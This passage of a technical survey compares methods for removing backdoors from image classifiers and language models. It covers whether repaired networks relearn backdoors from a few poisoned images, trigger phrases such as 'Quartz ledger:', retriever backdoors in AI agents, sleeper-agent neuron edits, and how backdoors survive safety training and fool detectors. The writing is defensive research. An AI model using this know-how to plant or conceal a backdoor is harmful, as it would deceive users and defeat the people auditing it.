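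### Path-Aware Minimization

Min and colleagues' remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), uses BTI-DBF to reconstruct triggered images and gives them their true labels. It then trains on these and the clean set with

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}\!\left(\theta+\rho\,\frac{\theta_{\text{bd}}-\theta}{\lVert\theta_{\text{bd}}-\theta\rVert_2}\right)$$

Before each update, PAM takes a step of length $\rho$ from the current weights back towards the backdoored network. It calculates the gradient there and applies it to the current weights. The backdoor works better at that point, so the reconstructed images still produce a loss after the current network has learned to classify them correctly. Training can finish only when the network is far enough from the backdoored one that a step of length $\rho$ back towards it does not make the network misclassify these images.

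In the setting of the table above, PAM's average ASR was 2.24% before relearning and 4.55% afterwards. Accuracy fell from 94.57% to 92.68%, about one percentage point more than it did with exact purification. After relearning, the average ASR was 0.95% on CIFAR-100 and 7.48% on Tiny ImageNet.

The direction of the step matters. FT-SAM also calculates its gradient at a nearby point, but chooses the one where the loss is highest. When Min and colleagues used FT-SAM with BTI-DBF's reconstructed images, relearning restored all four backdoors to at least 92%.

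These results favour searching for the trigger, but a reconstructed trigger is not enough without PAM's extra movement. The most durable repair uses the real trigger, and PAM needs an approximate one. BTI-DBF supplies that approximate trigger, yet models repaired with BTI-DBF alone relearned the backdoor almost completely. Min and colleagues did not report results for PAM with only clean images. It would probably work poorly, because the clean loss barely changes along the path and its gradient would contain little information about the backdoor.

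A defender using PAM also has to guess the setting $\rho$. On Blended, the ASR after relearning was 33.29% with $\rho=0.1$, 10.06% with 0.3 and 2.69% with 0.5. For the main CIFAR-10 results, Min and colleagues used 0.5 against two attacks and 0.9 against the other two. They suggest choosing $\rho$ by keeping accuracy above a floor such as 92%.

### A harder retest

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind FT-SAM) repeats the relearning test with up to ten attacks, adding several whose triggers share features with ordinary images, such as Refool, SIG and Narcissus. It also proposes a searching method, BI-BAU. For each clean image, BI-BAU looks for a change that sets off the backdoor in the original network but still lets the network under repair recognise the true class. It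 then trains on the altered images, protecting the weights that clean images need and encouraging changes to those that the altered images use.

Each cell gives the average ASR before and after relearning:

| Method | Search? | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact purification | Real trigger | 0.4% → 10.0% | 0.0% → 4.2% | 0.0% → 0.4% |
| BI-BAU, given the target class | Yes | 4.0% → 16.7% | 5.3% → 13.5% | 7.8% → 11.3% |
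| PAM | Yes | 12.9% → 45.2% | 14.8% → 64.6% | 0.0% → 31.9% |
| ANP | Yes | 17.1% → 51.4% | 34.7% → 82.0% | 10.6% → 63.5% |
| RNP | No | 27.2% → 53.0% | 21.3% → 37.9% | 15.9% → 73.3% |
| BTI-DBF | Yes | 25.5% → 68.3% | 2.4% → 76.0% | 13.9% → 35.5% |
| SAU | Yes | 10.8% → 77.7% | 20.9% → 85.5% | 9.3% → 45.6% |

The first number in each cell matters because some backdoors were still active before relearning. RNP, for example, left Narcissus with an ASR of 99.48% on CIFAR-10.

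Searching for the trigger gives no consistent advantage among the older methods. RNP, which doesn't search, resisted relearning better than ANP, BTI-DBF and SAU on Tiny ImageNet but worse than all three on GTSRB. PAM did much worse than in Min and colleagues' tests, especially against Refool, SIG and Narcissus, for which its ASR after relearning was 70% to 83% on CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to BTI-DBF, which has trouble reconstructing triggers whose features overlap with those of clean images.

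Even exact purification had one clear failure on CIFAR-10, where Refool's ASR rose from 2.6% to 70.8%. The published tables include no clean network for comparison, so it is hard to tell whether the backdoor survived or whether any network would have learned this trigger quickly.

The two studies report opposite results for the plain BadNets patch, although both used ResNet-18, a 10% poisoning rate and five triggered images for relearning. After relearning, Min and colleagues found an ASR of 100% for ANP and 1.47% for PAM, whereas Zhu and colleagues found 3.60% for ANP and 58.10% for PAM. The amount of pruning may partly explain the difference for ANP. It lowered accuracy by 3.75 points in Zhu and colleagues' study and only 0.44 in Min and colleagues', so it probably removed more of the network in the former. Durability seems to depend as much on how a method is run as on the choice of method.

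BI-BAU's lead also calls for some caution. Zhu and colleagues changed its settings for the attacks that are hardest to separate from the proper task, which a defender could not do without knowing the attack. When BI-BAU wasn't given the target class, its ASR after relearning was 12.5% on CIFAR-10 but 31.9% on Tiny ImageNet. Its average CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 90.3% to 84.2%. Exact purification lost about 3 points in the same tests, so some of this loss may be hard to avoid.

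Zhu and colleagues also looked for the backdoor inside the networks by comparing how the neurons that respond to the trigger behave before and after purification. They report a rescaled version of a score on which 0 matches a clean network and 1 matches the backdoored one. Converted back to the original scale, their BadNets figures are about 0.62 for ANP and 0.11 for SAU, so by this measure SAU removed far more of the backdoor. Yet after relearning, the ASR was 96.90% for SAU and 3.60% for ANP. Zhu and colleagues treat the two tests as supporting each other, but here the tests rank the two methods in opposite order. Apparently, a network can score as nearly clean on the neuron comparison and still relearn the backdoor from five images.

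### Can a defender get far enough away without the trigger?

People who skip the trigger search can reply that the diagnosis supports their approach. If purified networks stay too close to the backdoored one, a defender can force them further away without knowing the trigger. Wei and colleagues designed D3 on this principle before or around the time that Min and colleagues published their analysis of the path.

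Neither relearning study tested D3. FST's results suggest that D3 may also be vulnerable to relearning, because on a ResNet both methods enforce distance only in the last layer. The earlier layers can keep detecting the trigger, and a few triggered images may be enough to reconnect them to the target class. Enforcing distance throughout the network might make the removal last longer, but it risks overfitting a small clean set.

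OrthoPurify, Yang and colleagues' method, avoids the problem when the defender also has the public weights the attacker started from. Subtracting these from the suspect weights leaves the update that contains the backdoor. The defender then fine-tunes the public weights for eight steps on 64 clean samples to find the directions in which harmless training moves them. Without searching for a trigger, OrthoPurify removes the main directions of the suspect update that are more than 50° from the harmless ones.

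Yang and colleagues retrained the repaired models on between 10 and 500 poisoned samples. After Fine-Pruning or CLP, 50 samples were enough to make the backdoor strong again, while after OrthoPurify the attack success rate (ASR) rose much more slowly. Fine-Pruning is the fairer comparison, since CLP had left an ASR of at least 50% before any retraining. The test shows that OrthoPurify's repair lasts longer than pruning, but it does not show that the backdoor is gone, because it had no clean model as a control. Someone who has only the finished network, as in most CIFAR-10 experiments, cannot use the method.

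Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, take a middle course. They reconstruct what the trigger does inside the network and leave open what it looks like. Let $z_i$ be the features that the last layer receives for clean image $i$, and $w_k$ the last layer's weights for class $k$. For each class, they find the smallest single shift $s$ that would move every clean image into it:

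$$\min_s\ \tfrac12\lVert s\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)^{\top}(z_i+s)\ge 0\ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j\ne k$$

For each rival class $j$, only the image that is hardest to move matters. With 500 images and ten classes, this reduces 4,500 conditions to nine. The problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the true minimum, whereas a search through the whole network may not reach it. An unusually small shift identifies the target class, much as a small stencil does in Neural Cleanse. The defender then fine-tunes the network to classify clean images correctly even when the shift is added to their features.

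On a CIFAR-10 network, the calculated shift closely matched the change that the real trigger caused. Calculating this shift is still a trigger search in the broad sense, but a small one, and it doesn't matter whether the trigger is a patch or a warp. The method assumes that the trigger shifts all images in roughly the same way. The proof that a solution exists also requires at least as many features as classes. ResNet-18 has 512 features, which is enough for CIFAR-10 but too few for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, although a solution might still exist there.

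Low ASRs after this repair would not show whether it lasts. The shift is added after all the layers that detect the trigger, so the network could learn to resist the shift mainly by adjusting its last layer. FST's results suggest that adjusting the last layer alone would not prevent the network from relearning the backdoor.

### When relearning is a realistic danger

A backdoor can return in this way only if someone retrains the purified network on data that contains the attacker's trigger. A company that never changes the network's weights after purification is not exposed to this. But Song and colleagues cite related work in which suppressed backdoors stayed dormant and could later be reactivated, in some cases without any change to the weights.

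The danger is more realistic when a network is trained further after purification. A public repository might purify a network that thousands of people then fine-tune on their own data, or a company might keep updating a purified classifier with photographs that users upload. An attacker who planted the original backdoor would need to slip only a few more images into a later training set.

The purified network's history matters only when the attacker can add some poisoned images to its later training data, but not many. An incompletely repaired network then relearns the backdoor more easily than a clean network would learn it. With many poisoned images, the attacker can teach the backdoor to any network. With none, the network has nothing to relearn from, although further training on clean images can bring back a little of a backdoor, as Lin and colleagues saw with TSBD.

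Five triggered images in a set of 1,000 are 0.5% of the data, and attackers can also poison a network from scratch at that rate. Five images would be a smaller share of a larger fine-tuning set, and these tests don't show how many the attacker would need in that case.

The relearning test requires the trigger, so a defender cannot run it on a suspect network. They could plant a known backdoor in a similar network and compare how long different repairs last, though the same doubts apply about whether the result carries over. If they plan to retrain the suspect network on outside data, it may be easier to purify it after that training, or to purify it both before and after. A repair that only suppresses the backdoor is much less of a problem if nobody retrains the network afterwards.

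## Language models and other systems beyond image classifiers

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from networks that sort small photographs into a fixed list of classes. Both approaches are easier in this setting. Defenders who search for the trigger can adjust pixel values gradually and check each class in turn, while those who skip the search can collect a clean set that covers every class. Searching is harder with video and 3D data, and with language models both approaches largely lose these advantages.

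### Objects, video and point clouds

Karim and colleagues tested NFT, their mask-learning method, on three other kinds of task. The first uses VOC07, a set of everyday scenes with several objects in each. They call this task object detection, though the network only lists the objects and does not locate them. The trigger is a combination of real objects, such as a car, a person and a truck in the same picture. The second task uses UCF-101, a set of video clips of human actions. The attack adds a 20×20-pixel trigger to the frames and leaves the labels correct. The third uses point clouds, which represent solid objects as sets of points in space. The triggers for this task include a change in the object's orientation.

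Each cell gives the ASR, then the accuracy. For VOC07, the second figure is mean average precision, which measures how well the network ranks pictures that contain an object above those that don't. The point-cloud figures are averages over four attacks.

| Method | Search? | VOC07 | UCF-101 | Point clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 86.4%, 92.5% | 81.3%, 75.6% | 88.3%, 89.7% |
| ANP | Yes | 21.7%, 86.9% | – | 16.6%, 83.2% |
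| AWM | Yes | 26.6%, 87.3% | 20.8%, 70.1% | 16.4%, 84.0% |
| I-BAU | Yes | – | 20.4%, 70.6% | – |
| RNP | No | 19.2%, 87.6% | 17.0%, 70.3% | 12.5%, 84.5% |
| FT-SAM | No | 19.3%, 86.8% | 15.9%, 71.6% | 12.6%, 85.1% |
| NFT | No | 17.3%, 89.1% | 13.3%, 71.2% | 12.3%, 86.2% |

Every search-free method left a lower ASR than every searching method. The same was true on MS-COCO (another collection of everyday scenes), on a second video collection and for each point-cloud attack separately. The two groups overlapped on CIFAR-10, so these results are some of the clearest evidence that searching methods lose more effectiveness than search-free ones as the task gets harder.

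Karim and colleagues explain that it is hard to find the right trigger pattern by searching when there are many classes and several frames. A single 224×224 video frame has 150,528 colour values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. A search for a small change in pixel values is also unlikely to produce an image of a truck. These difficulties don't explain ANP's results, because ANP disturbs neurons without reconstructing the trigger.

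The differences are also modest, with ANP and FT-SAM only 2.4 points apart on VOC07. No method reduced the ASR below 7% in any of these tests, and without an unpoisoned network for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the remaining ASR comes from the backdoor.

The trigger in the VOC07 attack is a car, a person and a truck in the same picture. Ordinary photographs can contain all three, so the clean set may include the trigger with its correct labels. A defender who fine-tuned on those pictures would accidentally carry out a form of exact purification.

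### What changes with text

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example of a backdoor in a language model. The model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In the poisoned training examples, the question starts with "Quartz ledger:" and the model agrees with the user's wrong answer. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers "Lima", but it answers "Quito" if the question starts with that phrase. A defender who tests the model with questions would have to guess the phrase to discover the backdoor.

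Trying every possible trigger phrase is impractical, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{15}$ three-token phrases. An image search avoids this by changing the pixels a little at a time, but tokens can't be changed gradually. A search can instead adjust the numerical vectors that represent tokens inside the model, though the result may not correspond to any real text. The trigger also may not be a phrase. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists attacks that use rare tokens, whole sentences, altered characters, a writing style or a grammatical structure. Neural Cleanse looks for an abnormally small pattern, and it is unclear how to measure the size of a writing style.

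A second problem is that a language model can produce any text, so Neural Cleanse cannot run one search per output as it can for CIFAR-10's ten classes. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lazare, veni foras* that methods for reconstructing triggers look for a small pattern that forces a fixed class. But in an AI agent (a language model that can run commands and use other software), the trigger leads to an action that the model writes out token by token.

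Some backdoor attacks don't aim for a particular output, so there is no target class for a search to find. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) studied retrievers, models that find documents for an AI agent to read. One of their backdoors makes the retriever return irrelevant passages. They measured the agent's answers with F1, a score for how well an answer's words match the correct one. On one set of questions, the agent scored 55.5% with the original retriever. With the backdoored one, it scored 54.0% when the question didn't contain the trigger and 25.6% when it did. Across all their tests of this kind, the trigger lowered F1 by 18.8 to 30.9 points.

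The triggers included the ordinary words "author" and "how", so a defender's clean questions might contain a trigger by chance, as with the objects in VOC07.

Defenders who skip the trigger search have trouble finding a clean set that represents a language model's normal behaviour. Fifty images per class give a fair idea of what a CIFAR-10 network should do, but no similar collection covers everything a language model does, from translating poems to fixing code. A repair can therefore damage abilities that the clean set does not test. Measuring the ASR also takes more work, because each backdoor behaviour needs its own test, such as a language detector for a backdoor that switches the answer into French.

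*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered, and that words other than the original trigger also activated the backdoors. If this holds generally, searching for a trigger would be easier because the search would not have to find the exact phrase.

### Searching when the bad behaviour is known

Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knows what the bad behaviour is but not what triggers it. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", not arbitrary strings. Their methods learn a change to the model's internal activations that produces the bad behaviour, then interpret that change to work out the trigger. The methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

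*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* describes a benchmark that covers several kinds of attack, including a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none could reliably elicit the backdoor. This is a serious problem for repair, because a defender who knows only that a model is poisoned has no triggered inputs to train on.

### Clean training, and steering without the trigger

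Failures of search would matter less if clean training removed backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which presents groundwork for a scanner, notes that Anthropic tried a range of safety training methods on backdoored models and failed to remove the backdoors.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They planted backdoors in six language models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, each backdoor triggered by its own sequence of three uncommon words. As a control, they then trained the models for 20 steps on ordinary web text with no triggers (1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens per step, or about 84 million tokens in total). The ASRs did not change. Planting the backdoors had taken only 50 steps, so 20 steps of clean training was not trivially short. But this was plain training, so we can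 infer little from it about methods like FST or D3.

Activation steering instead adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it runs. Because the weights stay the same, steering can only suppress a backdoor, but it tests whether a defender can find the right vector without the trigger. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tried steering on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. A vector built from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect backdoored models did no better than random vectors. One built from the real trigger worked better, but the paper notes that a user would not know the trigger.

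They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. Clean accuracy can hide damage in image classifiers too, but the problem is probably worse in language models, because a model can still pick the right option from four when it can no longer write coherent sentences.

Methods that edit the weights can depend on the trigger too. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) estimates a backdoor's direction inside the model from 100 prompts, each with and without the trigger. When the backdoor made the model refuse requests, simply comparing triggered and ordinary responses gave a direction that mostly represented refusal itself, and removing it could have weakened the model's legitimate refusals. NEEDLE therefore pairs both versions of each prompt with the same ordinary response, so that the trigger is the only difference.

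### Removing a known backdoor to reach an unknown one

Bouger and colleagues' main experiment avoids searching for the trigger by having the defender plant a backdoor. The defender knows this backdoor's trigger, which makes exact purification possible. They asked whether removing the known backdoor would also remove others.

They used eight backdoors. Two switch the output to French or German, two make the text positive or negative, two force upper or lower case, and two make the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". They removed one backdoor at a time by training the model on web text in which 1% of the samples contained that backdoor's trigger, followed by the normal continuation.

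Removing one backdoor often removed or weakened others. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. In the Gaperon models, whose developers had planted the French and German backdoors during the original training, removing either one removed the other. But the average attack success rate of the two fixed-sentence backdoors stayed near 100% unless the removal training targeted one of them.

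To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the activations of every component in the model. If $\bar d_i$ lists the average changes from removal $i$, the distance between two removals is

$$\text{CASD}_{i,j}=\lVert \bar d_i-\bar d_j\rVert_1$$

They measured how far each removal was from the one that targeted the backdoor in question, on inputs containing that backdoor's trigger. The remaining ASR tended to be lower when this distance was smaller, with an average rank correlation between 0.875 and 0.945 in the four Llama and Qwen models (1 would be a perfect match). The ASR usually stayed high until the distance fell below some threshold and then dropped sharply, much as it did when Wei and colleagues moved an image classifier's weights along a straight line.

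A defender can't use this distance to check whether the method has worked, because calculating it requires the unknown trigger. Bouger and colleagues also acknowledge that all their triggers have the same form. The models may have learned just to ignore three odd words in the middle of a text, in which case another kind of trigger might still work.

The fixed-sentence result is the most worrying one for AI agents. An attacker who wants an agent to run a particular command needs it to write a fixed sequence of tokens, which is more like writing "MY NAME IS BOB" than switching to French. If that similarity matters, planting and removing a backdoor is least effective against the backdoors that could do the most harm.

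Xu, Hua and Xiao found that planting and removing a second backdoor with limited training improved their retriever's scores on backdoor detectors, but the original backdoor kept working. A better detector score after such a repair is therefore not evidence that the repair succeeded.

### When the defender has the poisoned data

*Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2026) repairs backdoored models that take a picture and a question and write an answer by gradually filling in blanks. These models can still answer when parts of the picture are blanked out. If a defender blanks out the part that contains the trigger, the backdoored model tends to give its normal answer.

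To find that part, their method, DiSP, scores each piece $i$ of the picture by

$$s_i=\tfrac12\,\Delta e_i^{\top}J_i^{\top}F J_i\,\Delta e_i$$

where $\Delta e_i$ is the change in the model's input when the piece is blanked out, $J_i$ describes how the scores of possible answers respond to that change, and $F$ weights those responses by the model's current probabilities. The result estimates how much the start of the answer depends on that piece. DiSP blanks out the highest-scoring pieces, records the model's new answer, and repeats this for the whole training set. It then fine-tunes the model on the original pictures with the new answers.

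The attack success rate (ASR) fell from over 90% to typically under 5%. With 45% of the pieces of clean pictures blanked out, the models kept about 89% to 91% of their normal score on MMMU, a benchmark of questions about images.

DiSP needs no clean set, but the defender must have all the poisoned training data, so it can't help someone who has only downloaded a model. Its final training set contains real triggered pictures with corrected answers. Wan and colleagues found that training on this set removed the backdoor better than retraining on only the clean part of the data. This supports the argument that triggered inputs with correct answers are the most useful training data, although DiSP obtains them without reconstructing the trigger.

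### Looking for altered neurons

A defender can also examine the weights directly, without a trigger or clean data, which suits cases where the attacker edits a finished model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (November 2026) reports that an attacker can backdoor an agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, and that advanced AI agents can spot the anomalous edits. In the underlying research, Zeng, Severi and colleagues had an AI agent build a detector. Without a clean copy of the model for comparison, the detector flagged 91.4% of the edited models in the test, with a false alarm rate of 9.7%.

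Suppose 50 of 1,000 downloaded models have been edited in this way. The detector would flag about 46 of them, along with about 92 of the 950 others, so two thirds of its alarms would be false. The detector is accurate enough for deciding which models to inspect more closely, but not for rejecting every model it flags.

Comparing the edited model with the original should make the edits easier to see. Zeng, Severi and colleagues explain that this attack makes large changes to a few neurons, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the base model, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues for analysing weights when developers publish a model but keep its training data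 private, because substitute data can't be guaranteed to include an unknown trigger.

Finding the altered neurons makes repair much simpler, though it doesn't itself repair the model. The attack uses neurons that are nearly inactive on ordinary inputs, the ones Fine-Pruning was designed to remove. Zeng, Severi and colleagues caution that this makes the neurons candidates for pruning but doesn't prove that any particular pruning rule would remove them. NFT would probably perform poorly here, as it is expected to with dormant neurons in image classifiers.

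The detector's results apply to direct edits of a few neurons. A backdoor learned from poisoned training data could be spread over far more of the network, as Wang and colleagues suggested for BadNets, and might be less conspicuous in the weights.
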